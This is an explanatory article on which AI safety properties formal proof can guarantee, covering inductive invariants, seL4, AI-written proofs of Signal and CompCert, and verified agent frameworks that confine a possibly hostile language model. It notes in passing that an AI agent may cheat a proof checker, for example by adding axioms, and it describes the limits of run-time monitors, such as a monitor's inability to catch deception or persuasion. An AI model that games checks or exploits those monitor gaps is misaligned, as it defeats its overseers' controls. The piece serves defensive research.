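# Which AI safety properties can be formally proved, and which cannot

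## Proof by induction and what it needs

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system, such as a program or an aircraft controller, meets a precise statement of what it must or must not do. It grew out of work on program correctness in the 1960s. One of its main tools is a form of induction, which shows that a system will always stay in an acceptable condition if it starts in one and no single step can take it out.

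*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes such proofs for AI, arguing that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a system that could do serious damage. Developers would build a guarantee from a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings), a safety specification (a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable) and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

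### What a formal proof consists of

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, calls a proof formal if it has enough detail, in a precise enough system of rules, for a computer to check it. An informal proof has to convince an intelligent, sceptical human.

Such a proof needs a model, a specification and a derivation. The model is usually a state machine. *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 2024) describes a state machine as a set of states, a set of initial states and a relation giving the possible next states from any state. A state is an assignment of values to variables. The specification is a statement in a formal language about what the machine must or must not do. The derivation goes from the model to the specification in steps that a program can check one at a time.

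Take an agent that buys things for its owner and has a budget of 10. The model has two variables: s, the amount spent, and p, a non-negative amount reserved for purchases in progress. Both start at 0. The agent can take two kinds of step:

- **Reserve.** For any non-negative amount a, if s + p + a ≤ 10, the agent may add a to p.
- **Commit.** The agent adds p to s and resets p to 0.

The specification is s ≤ 10, in every state that the agent can reach.

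A tester would run the agent many times and check s. Suppose the programmer forgot the outstanding reservations and wrote the condition for reserving as s + a ≤ 10. Every test in which the agent commits right after each reservation would pass, because p is 0 whenever the program evaluates the condition. But two reservations of 6 in a row, followed by a commit, would spend 12. A tester would find this error only by trying the right order of steps, and the number of possible orders grows very fast with the length of the run. Lamport made the same point in 1977 about programs with several processes running at once, which have too many possible execution sequences to test exhaustively.

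The record with AI systems is similar. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before release and that users got around its precautions within a day. They grant that extensive tests can support a numerical estimate. A million miles of driving without intervention suggests a failure rate below one per million miles, but only while the roads and other drivers stay as they were in the test.

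### From a true property to an inductive one

An invariant is a condition that holds in every state the system can reach. The condition s ≤ 10 is an invariant of the correctly written agent, but to confirm this directly one would have to follow every run. Induction replaces the runs with checks on single steps. Shoham (2018), in *Undecidability of Inferring Linear Integer Invariants*, gives the standard three conditions on a formula I:

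1. **Initiation.** Every initial state satisfies I.
2. **Consecution.** If a state satisfies I and the system takes any one step, the new state satisfies I.
3. **Safety.** Every state that satisfies I also satisfies the property under proof.

Initiation and consecution make I an inductive invariant. The safety condition connects it to the specification.

The obvious candidate for I is the property itself, s ≤ 10, but it fails the check for commits. Initiation holds because s starts at 0, and reserving preserves the property because it leaves s unchanged. However, the state s = 9, p = 5 satisfies s ≤ 10, and a commit from that state gives s = 14.

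The agent can never reach s = 9, p = 5, because the condition on reserving would have blocked it. The proof still fails, since consecution must hold for every state that satisfies the formula, including states that no run reaches, and the formula s ≤ 10 does not constrain p. Feldman, Immerman and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference*, call a failing pair of states like this a counterexample to induction. Such a counterexample can mean that the system is faulty or, as here, that the formula is too weak.

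To fix a weak formula, we strengthen it to exclude the troublesome states. In all of these states, s + p is more than 10, which is exactly when a commit overspends, so s + p ≤ 10 is a natural candidate for the new formula. Excluding the states one by one, starting with s = 9, p = 5 and then s = 9, p = 6, would never end because s ≤ 10 puts no limit on p.

- At the start, s + p = 0.
- After a reservation, s is unchanged and p has grown by a. The new total is s + p + a, which is the quantity that the agent has just compared with 10.
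- After a commit, the new s is the old s + p and the new p is 0, so the total is what it was before.
- Since p is never negative, s ≤ s + p ≤ 10.

The last line uses the fact that p ≥ 0, which needs its own short induction: p starts at 0, a reservation adds a non-negative amount, and a commit resets p to 0. A proof checker would not accept the conclusion without this step, though a human reader might.

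This short proof covers runs of any length, with the steps in any order, and works equally well for a budget of a million instead of 10. It also exposes the programmer's mistake without searching through runs. The state s = 0, p = 6 satisfies s + p ≤ 10, but the faulty condition s + a ≤ 10 allows a further reservation of 6, which raises s + p to 12.

Lamport's own example is similar. A producer process puts messages into a buffer that holds up to b messages, and a consumer process takes them out. The property to prove is that the number of messages n always lies between 0 and b. This property is true, but the proof needs a stronger formula that relates n to the two counters the processes consult and to the point each process has reached in its program. The formula must hold even after the producer has stored a message but before it has updated its counter.

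### Dividing a proof among components

Large systems consist of parts that run side by side, and the number of combined states can grow exponentially with the number of parts (Amla, Emerson and colleagues, 2003). The budget agent has 66 reachable states when amounts are in whole units. Ten such agents, each with its own budget, have 66 to the power of 10 combined states, more than a billion billion.

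A compositional proof avoids checking every combination of the parts' states. It establishes a guarantee for each part under stated assumptions about the others, then combines the guarantees. Suppose two agents, A and B, share the budget of 10, and the owner gives A a ceiling of 6 and B a ceiling of 4. The argument above shows that A's spending plus its reservations never exceed 6, assuming B does not alter A's figures. The same argument with 4 in place of 6 covers B. Adding the two inequalities gives total spending of at most 10, without checking the 420 combinations of A's 28 states with B's 15.

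The proof needs more care if the agents depend on each other's good behaviour. Suppose each agent can transfer any part of its ceiling that it has neither spent nor reserved, by lowering its own ceiling and raising the other's by the same amount. A now stays within its ceiling only if B never lowers A's ceiling, and B relies on A in the same way. *A Logical View of Composition* sets out the rule one would like to use here. If the first component satisfies "M2 implies M1" and the second satisfies "M1 implies M2", then the two running together satisfy both M1 and M2. This reasoning is circular and, in general, unsound. For example, if each agent pays its share of a bill only after the other has paid, each satisfies "if the other eventually pays, so do I", but neither ever pays.

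The rule becomes sound, under some further hypotheses, when M1 and M2 only forbid things. Any violation then happens at a definite step, which allows induction over steps. If each agent can break its guarantee only after the other has, and neither has done so up to a given step, then neither does so at the next step. By induction neither ever does, so the argument is no longer circular. In *Conjoining Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport build this into the form of the specification by requiring the component's guarantee to stay true for at least one step longer than its assumption about the environment.

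A decomposition saves more work when the parts share less. If A and B drew on a single pool with no separate ceilings, each agent's steps could invalidate facts that the other's proof relied on, and the proof would have to rule this out case by case. Lamport's retrospective gives a very small example, in which two processes each add 1 to a variable x and stop. Even there, proving that x rises by 2 requires formulas about where the other process is in its program.

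With a shared pool, the proof also depends on the easily overlooked assumption that checking the total and making a reservation are one indivisible step. Suppose spending and reservations total 4, and both agents read this figure before either makes a new reservation. Each concludes that it can reserve 6 and does so, which brings the total to 16. The proof of s + p ≤ 10 contains no error, but it doesn't apply to the real system, where one agent can make a reservation between the other's check and reservation.

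### Safety, liveness and hyperproperties

The specification s ≤ 10 sets a limit but doesn't require any purchases, so an agent that never buys anything satisfies it. Lamport's *Liveness* gives a similar example, in which a program whose processes never enter their critical sections (code that only one process may run at a time) trivially satisfies the rule that no two may be there together. Owners also want the agent to buy things, and a requirement that something happen needs a different kind of proof.

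Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction precise. They model a run as an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeated forever if the run stops. A property is a set of runs, and a system has the property if all its runs are in the set.

- A **formal safety property** is one whose every violation shows in a finite initial stretch of the run. If a run violates the property, there is a point after which no continuation could repair it. Once s has passed 10, nothing later changes the fact.
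- A **liveness property** is one that no finite stretch can refute. However the run has gone so far, some continuation satisfies the property. "The agent eventually commits what it has reserved" is an example, since a commit may always come later.

They also proved that every property of runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. "Safety" in this formal sense is much narrower than in "AI safety", which covers any property that people want for safety's sake. Dalrymple and colleagues say explicitly that they use the word in the wider sense.

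Proofs of formal safety properties use invariants. Some of these properties, such as "no purchase without earlier approval", depend on the order of events and cannot be checked from a single state of the original model, but adding variables that record past events always turns them into invariants.

Proving liveness requires a measure that decreases with every step that delays the required event and cannot decrease forever. For the budget agent, this measure can be the remaining budget, 10 − s − p. If every reservation is a whole number of at least 1, each one lowers the measure by at least 1, and when the measure reaches 0, the agent can only commit. An agent that keeps acting must therefore commit after at most ten reservations.

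The liveness property is false under the original rules, because they let the agent reserve an amount of 0 for ever without committing anything. Allowing fractions also breaks the argument, since reservations of 1, ½, ¼ and so on never use up the budget. The proof also needs the assumption that the agent keeps acting, because an agent that stops makes no progress. The bound s ≤ 10 holds in all three cases, so proving that an agent stays within budget does not show that it will ever buy anything.

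Some requirements concern sets of runs rather than single runs. Suppose the agent knows the highest price its owner would pay and must not reveal it to sellers. No individual run shows a leak, because whether a payment of 7 reveals anything depends on what the agent would have paid if the secret had been different. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the term "hyperproperties" for properties of sets of runs. Its examples include noninterference, which requires that secret inputs have no effect on what an outsider observes, and a limit on the mean response time over all of a system's runs. According to *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025), requirements about knowledge and robustness are also hyperproperties.

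Many hyperproperties can be proved by comparing runs. For the budget agent, we run two copies side by side, with the same offers from sellers but different secrets, and call the second copy's variables s′ and p′. If the agent works out each reservation from the offers alone, then the formula "s = s′ and p = p′" holds at the start and every step preserves it, so the two copies always make the same payments. This reduces a property of two runs to an ordinary invariant of a single system containing both copies. Clarkson and Schneider proved that the method works, with k copies, for every hyperproperty whose violations always show in finite stretches of at most k runs.

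They had no complete method for properties that can't be checked with a fixed number of copies of the system. One of their examples is a system that splits secrets into shares and must never output all the shares of any secret. Since the number of shares has no upper limit, no fixed number of copies is enough.

A hyperproperty that holds for a model can also fail once an engineer fills in the details. The model above lets the agent reserve any amount that fits, so the possible payments are the same whatever the secret is. The model therefore permits a program that always reserves the secret amount if it fits. This program still keeps s ≤ 10, because removing runs from a system cannot break a property of individual runs, but it reveals the secret.

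### When a short proof exists

Every safe system has an inductive invariant, namely the set R of all states the system can reach. R contains the initial states, every step from a state in R leads to a state in R, and, because the system is safe, every state in R satisfies the property. R therefore meets all three conditions. Saying that an inductive invariant exists adds nothing to saying that the system is safe, and requiring a system to have "inductive structure" excludes no safe system unless further conditions are added.

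An inductive proof of a property is practical if some inductive invariant implies the property, is short to write down, and has three conditions that a machine can check with little computation. The invariant must include every state in R and exclude every bad state, but it need not describe R exactly. A simple formula that includes many unreachable states often works better than an exact one.

Feldman and colleagues give an example where the difference in the work required is extreme. A program stores a number in n bits, starts it at zero and repeatedly adds even amounts to it. The property to prove is that the bits are never all 1, which holds because the number stays even. Even with a complication that lets any of the n bits be the lowest one, the invariant takes only n short clauses, whereas a method that excluded dangerous states individually would have to exclude exponentially many.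 With 64 bits, that is 64 clauses against more than nine billion billion odd numbers.

Whether a short invariant exists also depends on the language it is written in. Shoham describes a program that takes a positive integer x, computes x² in one loop and 2x² in a second loop by repeated addition, and then asserts that the second result is twice the first. The assertion is always true, but no inductive invariant in linear integer arithmetic, which allows sums and inequalities but not products of variables, can prove it.

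A linear formula in that language describes a finite number of regions, each of which contains the midpoint of any two of its points (if the midpoint has whole-number coordinates). After the first loop, the program can be in infinitely many different states, one for each x, so some region must contain two states with even values of x, and therefore their midpoint. For example, the first result is 4 when x = 2 and 16 when x = 4. Their midpoint has x = 3 and a first result of 10, which no run reaches. From that state, the second loop produces 18, but twice the first result is 20. Any such formula that covers all the reachable states therefore also includes a state that leads to a violation. If products are allowed, there is a short invariant: each partial result equals x times the number of additions made so far.

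An invariant is a certificate, meaning that its validity implies the property and that checking it is generally much easier than finding it. For systems with finitely many true-or-false variables, a SAT solver, which is a program that decides whether a logical formula has a solution, can check an invariant in a few queries. Feldman and colleagues showed that deciding whether a reasonably short invariant exists belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be harder, and intractable even with a perfect SAT solver. They also showed that a broad family of search methods, which learn about the system only through queries about what one step can do, needs exponentially many queries in the worst case. No procedure can decide safety for every program with unbounded memory. Engineers can avoid many of these worst cases by designing a system with its proof in mind. The budget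 agent is easy to verify because it compares s + p + a with the limit before it reserves anything.

### What induction leaves open

A proof doesn't always need a clever invariant. For a small finite system, a computer can check every reachable state, which is as rigorous as any other method. The budget agent has 66 such states. With a budget of a million it would have about 500 billion, and with arbitrary fractions it would have infinitely many, but the inductive proof would still take only a few lines.

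A system with a valid inductive proof can still be unsafe in practice. The specification may omit something that matters. For example, the agent may keep s within 10, as proved, but sign its owner up for a subscription that charges 5 a month from next year. The world model may also be wrong, as it was for the two agents that read the shared pool at the same moment.

An error in the model also undermines the claim that a proof covers all time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that provably meets its specification in the model for n steps should then meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 37 per cent after a thousand steps. The proof remains valid for the model, but it gives less assurance about the real world as the number of steps grows.

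Specifications become harder to write as systems face tasks and situations that nobody listed when building them. A spending limit needs two variables, but a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice needs a definition of harm and a detailed account of what happens when people act on advice. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither is easy to supply. A proof about the chatbot's text alone would relate inputs to outputs, but the rule is meant to prevent harmful outcomes.

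The trusted base is everything the guarantee depends on that the proof does not cover. For the budget agent, it includes the proof checker, the compiler that turned the program into machine code, the hardware, and the assumption that money leaves the account only through a commit. Every verified system has a trusted base, even the seL4 operating-system kernel, one of the most thoroughly verified pieces of software.

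How far a proof can go for a particular AI system therefore depends on four questions:

- Can anyone state the property in a formal language, so that satisfying the statement amounts to having what people wanted?
- Is the model of the system and its surroundings accurate enough, for as long as the guarantee has to last?
- Is there a compact invariant, or a way to divide the system into parts with simple guarantees, that makes the proof affordable?
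- What is left in the trusted base, and how good are the reasons for trusting it?

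## Verified software: the seL4 kernel and Signal's encryption library

Formal proof has been most successful with conventional software. A programming language or processor can have a precise mathematical definition, which serves as the model for the proof, and engineers can write the code in a way that makes it easier to prove correct. AI systems also depend on conventional software, since they run on operating systems and send data through encryption libraries.

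### How the seL4 proof works

A kernel is the part of an operating system with full control over the hardware. It determines which program runs next and which memory each program may use, so one error in it can expose everything on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, which does only this core work and leaves file systems, networking and most device drivers to ordinary programs. A program needs a capability, an unforgeable token, to use an object such as a region of memory.

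Klein and colleagues (2009), in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, proved that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C do only what an abstract specification allows. They described the kernel at three levels of detail in Isabelle, a proof assistant (a program in which people write proofs and which checks every step):

- **Abstract specification.** This gives the effect of each kernel call but no algorithm. When the kernel chooses what to run next, for example, it may pick any thread (one strand of a program's execution) that is ready.
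- **Executable specification.** This adds data structures and algorithms. The kernel now keeps queues of ready threads and picks from the one with the highest priority.
- **C code.** A formal definition of a subset of C gives the source code a mathematical meaning.

A lower level refines a higher one if the higher level allows everything that the lower one can do. The proof requires a relation between the states of the two levels. The starting states must be related, and whenever the lower level takes a step from a related pair of states, the higher level must have a matching step that leaves the two states related. This is the same induction as for the budget agent, except that the invariant concerns a pair of states.

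If the executable specification picks thread 7 from a queue to run next, the abstract specification can pick thread 7 too, provided that thread 7 is ready. The proof therefore needs the invariant that every thread in a queue is ready, and every kernel call must preserve it. Other invariants are that kernel objects never overlap in memory and that every reference points to an object of the right type. The invariants depend on one another. For example, deleting an object is harmless only if the kernel has removed every reference to it, so the proof also needs invariants about where those references are.

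The designers made this easier by having the kernel handle one call at a time. The verified version runs on a single processor core and responds to interrupts only at a few chosen points, so no other kernel code can run halfway through a check. That kind of overlap caused the error when two agents read the same budget.

The seL4 proof is about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for each line of C. It took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into seL4 itself and the rest into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse.

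### From correct to secure

A kernel that follows its specification is secure only if the specification is secure, so two later proofs addressed the specification's security. In *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (2011), Sewell and colleagues proved that a program can change only the data that its capabilities, and those it can obtain from other programs, permit. Because this property concerns individual runs of the system, it carries over from the abstract specification to the C code.

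Confidentiality took more work to prove because it is a hyperproperty, like the secrecy of the shopping agent's top price, and refinement can break it. For example, a kernel could use one program's secret to choose which ready thread to run next and still refine the abstract specification. Murray and colleagues (2013), in *seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*, removed choices of this kind from the specification and gave each group of programs fixed turns on the processor. This let them prove noninterference for the C code.

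The original proof assumed that the compiler translated the C code correctly. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2013) removed that assumption by proving, mostly automatically, that the machine code produced by an ordinary compiler refines the C code.

The proofs assume that the hardware behaves as modelled and that the code that starts the kernel and some 600 lines of assembly are correct. The confidentiality theorem also leaves out timing channels, because its model does not include how long operations take. A program might learn a secret by timing its own memory accesses, whose speed depends on what other programs have left in the processor's cache. The Spectre attacks, disclosed in 2018, work in roughly this way. They show that real processors can leak information through channels the model omits, which is consistent with the theorem.

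Within these limits, the theorems hold for every program that runs on the kernel, so nobody needs to understand or verify a program to confine it, even if the program is an AI system.

### What attackers could do to a verified aircraft

From 2012, the US defence research agency DARPA tested this kind of confinement in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) describe in *The HACMS Program*. The test vehicles included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. At the start, a red team of professional attackers could take control of the quadcopter.

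The engineers then rebuilt the software. They used seL4 to separate components, wrote flight-control code in languages that rule out common memory errors, and analysed the design to check that components communicated only through approved channels. They did not prove every line of the vehicles' code correct. The red team had six weeks and the full source code of the rebuilt quadcopter, but could not break into it.

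The engineers deliberately left some of the helicopter's software unverified. A copy of Linux ran the camera in its own compartment on top of seL4, and the red team received full administrator rights inside it. The red team could crash Linux, but could not get out of the compartment or disturb the flight.

The red team attacked the whole vehicle, including the hardware and the unverified code, so its failure gives some evidence about the parts that had to be assumed correct in the proofs. This evidence is weaker than a proof, because a better team might have succeeded.

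### The proof of Signal's machine code

The Signal protocol encrypts messages between two people so that nobody in between can read them, and apps including Signal and WhatsApp use it. In November 2026, Google DeepMind published machine-checked proofs about libsignal, the protocol's reference implementation. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes them as the first to connect the security of a widely used cryptographic protocol to its unmodified code.

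The team verified a compiled program for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm instruction set, rather than the source code. The proof therefore doesn't depend on the compiler being correct, but it does require a mathematical definition of what each machine instruction does. The program was a small command-line tool that linked to libsignal, set up a conversation between two people and exchanged messages (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

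The main theorems concern what an attacker can learn or forge:

- **Handshake secrecy.** An attacker cannot learn the secret that the two people establish when they first make contact.
- **Authentication.** An attacker cannot pass off a message as coming from one of them.
- **Forward secrecy.** Stealing today's keys does not reveal earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security.** If an attacker steals keys but then loses access to the device, later messages become secure again.

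Some of the proofs are symbolic, which means they assume that encryption is perfect and nobody can read a message without the key. Others are computational, which means they model the attacker as an algorithm with limited computing time and show that breaking the protocol would require breaking one of the cryptographic operations it uses. According to EconoTimes, the computational proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers, and protection against a future quantum computer rests only on a symbolic proof of handshake secrecy.

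ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that researchers worked with AI models to write the specifications, and that human experts reviewed every one. Other agents then wrote the proofs on their own in the Lean language. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, about 1.2 million lines dealt with the protocol and 5.3 million with the machine code. The agents flagged about 1 per cent of the codebase for people to recheck. The whole effort took four weeks.

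These 6.5 million lines depend on about 26,000 lines that nobody proved, which contain the security specifications and the definition of the AArch64 instructions. The unproved part is three times as long as seL4's C code. If it contains an error, the software could be insecure even though the theorems are true.

To test the specifications, the team put two long-fixed bugs back into copies of the program. In both cases the agents proved that the faulty version violated a security theorem. This is stronger evidence than a failure to verify the faulty versions, because a search for a proof can fail for many reasons. It shows that the specifications rule out these two bugs, though not necessarily every bug. The team found no new flaws in the current code, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*.

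The proofs leave out much of what a user would call "Signal", including key generation and the phone apps. All the theorems would still hold if an app copied every message to a third party before encrypting it. Within libsignal, the proofs cover only the parts that the small test program used. Libnanews' *Signal* adds that the proofs represent the low-level cryptographic operations with contracts, which are statements of what each operation should do, and assume that the code fulfils them.

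### Why nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof

Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, can check 6.5 million lines of proof, which no person could read carefully enough to vouch for. Its kernel (unrelated to an operating-system kernel) is a comparatively small program that applies fixed rules and rejects any proof with an invalid step. *Quantum Cryptography and Autoformalization in Lean* (2026) describes the kernel as checking each proof against its theorem statement. An agent may guess, make mistakes or try to cheat, but an attempted proof of a false statement should still fail.

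The same division of labour appears in CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that the assembly code it produces behaves as the source program allows. The compiler works in a series of passes, each with its own proof, and the proofs combine into a guarantee for the whole compiler. A complicated, unverified algorithm chooses which values to keep in the processor's registers. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a verified checker examines the algorithm's output on every compilation. If the output is wrong, compilation fails, so the guarantee still holds.

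Verification still depends on the proof checker being correct. *AI Used to Verify Toughest Mathematics Proof Yet*, an item from the news aggregator AInauten, mentions a demonstration in which a bug in the verification method allowed a false AI-generated proof to pass. Running the same proof through several independently written checkers reduces this risk, because a false proof would pass them all only if each had a bug that made it accept the proof.

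An agent could also add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and derive the theorem from it. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues searched 75,348 declarations in their Lean version of CompCert and found only Lean's three standard axioms.

They also had a problem that no proof checker could have detected. AI agents had translated CompCert's definitions and theorem statements into Lean from Rocq, an older proof assistant. The first audit showed that 1,091 theorem statements had become simply "True". A proof of "True" is trivial and valid, so the project had built without errors. If the team had started the proofs without an audit, it would have had more than a thousand valid proofs that established nothing about CompCert.

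### Is verification still too expensive?

Verified software is rare, mainly because verification has taken so much labor. At seL4's rate of 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C, verifying a program of ten million lines would take about 23,000 person-years. The first verified version of CompCert took about three person-years. Even for Signal, verifying the full codebase was "still some distance away", according to Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, which describes earlier proofs about the core of one new component.

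Results from 2026 weaken this objection considerably. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong et al., 2026) reports that an AI system constructed a new proof of Curve25519-dalek, a widely used cryptographic library, in 11.4 hours for $466.99. The original proof had taken three people five months. One expert directing AI agents moved the core of CompCert to Lean in about six weeks, and only three of the expert's 1,071 interventions gave technical direction. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation behind Lean, cites a proof about part of the compiler for Move, a smart-contract language. That proof took 27 working days with AI help, compared with an estimated five to six months without it.

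These comparisons make the AI systems look somewhat better than they should. Sun and colleagues gave their system the contract for each public function and a trusted library of mathematical facts. Wang and colleagues had a complete set of definitions, theorems and proofs to work from. DeepMind has not disclosed what the Signal proofs cost, and UA.News notes that earlier verification by Signal's developers made the work faster. All these projects also concern compilers or cryptography, where experts have spent decades working out what correct behaviour is.

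So finding a proof now takes little effort once somebody has settled the definitions and the theorem. In a passage of its paper quoted by Tom's Hardware, the DeepMind team writes that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", and reports that specifications took most of its effort.

### A correct proof of the wrong thing

Even a short specification is easy to get wrong. Suppose the specification for a program that sorts a list of numbers requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Also requiring the output to be as long as the input excludes that program, but not one that replaces every number with zero.

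Requiring the output to contain the same values as the input still isn't enough. Given 3, 1, 3, a program could return 1, 1, 3, which is in order, has the right length and contains the same values, 1 and 3. The correct condition is that each value occurs exactly as many times in the output as in the input. Together with ascending order, this leaves only one possible output for any list of numbers.

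A proof checker would accept valid proofs about every one of these wrong programs. Such errors may become more common as proofs become easier to produce, because an AI system that writes both the program and the proof has less work to do when the specification is weak. The LessWrong essay *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* raises the related objection that formal code can be sloppy too, so formal methods may not make AI-written code trustworthy.

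Specialists as well as beginners make these mistakes. In *Quantum Cryptography and Autoformalization in Lean*, researchers used AI agents to formalise protocols by which two parties, Alice and Bob, agree on a secret key. A human reviewer noticed that one AI-written definition computed the key from Alice's and Bob's strings combined, although neither had access to both. Nobody could have carried out that protocol, so a theorem about its security would have been worthless.

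People can check a specification indirectly by proving further facts that should follow from it, as the seL4 researchers did with integrity, by confirming that it excludes known bugs, as DeepMind did, or by testing it on examples. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) is named for the task of turning what a user informally wants into specifications that a machine can check. Lahiri argues that the hardest part is validating the specification, because only the user can say whether it is right, and he suggests using tests and brief questions to the user to find the gaps. For the sorting program, a tool might ask whether 1, 1, 3 is an acceptable answer for 3, 1, 3. The user can answer at once without reading any logic, but a person or a tool must first think of the question.

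## What an AI agent is permitted to do

The proof that the shopping agent stays within its budget holds however the agent chooses what to buy and whatever amount it tries to reserve, because the program compares s + p + a with the limit every time. The proof would still hold if a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, made the choices.

An AI agent built on a language model also contains ordinary software, often called an agentic framework. The framework passes information to the model, reads the action the model proposes and carries it out. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves that a framework enforces certain rules whatever the model proposes. The proof makes no assumptions about the model's training, abilities or aims, so it also applies to a model that an attacker controls.

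### A model that may return anything

Moon and Varshney wrote their proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They represent the language model as a procedure with no body and specify only the type of value it returns. Dafny must therefore check the framework for every value of that type.

The type is a fixed list of the kinds of action the framework accepts, such as reading a file or calling a tool. The model can choose any action on the list and fill in the details freely. The framework responds to each action with a boundary event, which is either an effect on the outside world or, if the framework refuses the action, a "no effect" event. The rules define which boundary events may occur, given the action and the framework's state before and after the step.

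Suppose an agent handles a company's bills and must make no payment without a recorded approval. The language model has two kinds of action:

- **Ask.** The model names a payee and an amount. A manager approves or refuses, and the framework adds the request and the answer to a numbered list.
- **Pay.** The model gives a number k. If entry k is marked "approved", the framework pays the payee and amount in that entry and changes the mark to "paid". Otherwise it does nothing.

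The proof must show that every payment matches an entry that was marked "approved" just before the payment and is no longer marked "approved" just after it. The second condition prevents the agent from using one approval twice. The proof covers either answer the manager could give to each request, so it makes no assumption about the manager's judgement.

### The induction over steps

The soundness theorem compares the framework with a simpler, abstract version. For the bill-paying agent, the abstract version can be a set U of approved requests that the agent has not yet paid. Asking for approval may add a request to U. An attempt to pay request k makes the payment and removes k from U if k is in U, and otherwise does nothing. Every payment in the abstract version therefore uses up an approval, whatever actions the language model takes.

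Moon and Varshney carry this result over to the framework by refinement, as in the seL4 proof, except that both levels must also respond to the same action. For the bill-paying agent, the two states are related if U contains exactly the entries marked "approved" in the framework's list. The proof has three conditions:

1. **Initial states.** The two starting states are related. In the example, the list and U are both empty.
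2. **Step simulation.** Whenever the framework takes a step from a related pair of states, the abstract version can take a step with the same action, produce a matching event and reach a state that is again related to the framework's.
3. **Safety preservation.** If the abstract step obeys the abstract rule, the framework's step obeys the framework's rule.

We check step simulation for each kind of action. When the manager approves a request, the framework adds an approved entry and the abstract version adds the same request to U. When the manager refuses, the framework adds a refused entry and U stays the same. If the model submits an approved entry k for payment, U contains k because the states are related, so both versions make the same payment. The framework then marks k "paid" and the abstract version removes it from U. If k is missing, refused or already paid, U does not contain k and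 neither version pays.

The framework and its abstract version start in related states, and by step simulation each step of the framework has a matching abstract step. By induction, any run of the framework has a matching abstract run with exactly the same actions. The abstract version obeys its rule for every sequence of actions, so by safety preservation the result also holds at each step of the framework.

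The theorem covers every sequence of actions a model could take, so it holds even if the model plans ahead, acts at random or changes its approach after a refusal.

The check would also expose a bug in the framework. If the programmer forgot to change the mark to "paid", the list would still show entry k as approved after a payment, but U would no longer contain it. The states would not be related, so Dafny would reject the proof.

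### What Moon and Varshney verified

The researchers verified PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines that does not make payments. They proved that an agent running on it reads files only within a chosen folder, calls only tools on an approved list and stops after a fixed number of steps. As far as they know, nobody had previously verified an agentic framework in this way.

Dafny translated the verified code into Python, the language PocketFlow runs in. The theorem is about the Dafny model, so the Python program was also tested with a mix of permitted and forbidden actions. It recorded only permitted events.

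PocketFlow is a favourable case for formal proof because the verified part accepts only four kinds of action. Frameworks in commercial use can have dozens, and each adds cases to the proof. Moon and Varshney leave larger frameworks such as LangChain to future work.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

A framework that refuses forbidden actions is a kind of run-time monitor. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that track a system's steps and stop the system when the next step would break the policy. Such a monitor has information only about the run so far, so it must evaluate each run by itself, reject a violation even if a later step might repair it, and reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Schneider showed that any policy enforceable under these requirements is a formal safety property.

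A monitor can enforce the rule "never write outside this folder", because a single write outside the folder breaks it at once. It can also enforce "no payment without a recorded approval" if it keeps track of earlier approvals. Basin et al. (2012) give access rules that depend on past events as a typical example of an enforceable policy.

A monitor cannot enforce the property "the agent eventually answers the user." This is a liveness property, so there is never a moment when the monitor should intervene. In Schneider's example, a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else before providing the service, but it cannot stop the seller from doing nothing.

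Adding a deadline to the requirement that an agent answer the user makes it a formal safety property, but a monitor may not be able to enforce it. If the agent must answer within 60 seconds, stopping it does not prevent the deadline from passing. If the limit is 20 steps, the monitor can stop the agent before step 21, which satisfies the rule but leaves the user without an answer. A monitor that can also insert its own actions could send "I could not finish this task" at step 20, which would guarantee a reply, though not a useful one.

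Secrecy is a hyperproperty, so a monitor that checks one run at a time cannot enforce it exactly. The monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on sending any message after reading a confidential file, but this also blocks harmless messages.

The rule "The agent does not mislead the user" fails for a different reason. A misleading message is sent at a definite moment, so the rule could have the form of a safety property. But Schneider's monitor must compute whether to allow each step, and whether a message misleads depends on the facts and on how the user will understand it. The event "message sent" contains neither. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their method for this reason. If the bill-paying agent gives the manager a false reason for a request and the manager approves it, the payment still satisfies the rule requiring approval.

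Moon and Varshney argue that many of the most serious agent failures cross a boundary that software can check. Their examples include sending out confidential data, making irreversible payments, deleting files and tampering with monitoring equipment. The argument is convincing for harm that an agent does directly, but weaker for harm it does by persuading a person to act, because the framework can check only the agent's message, which is permitted.

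### Every effect must pass through the interface

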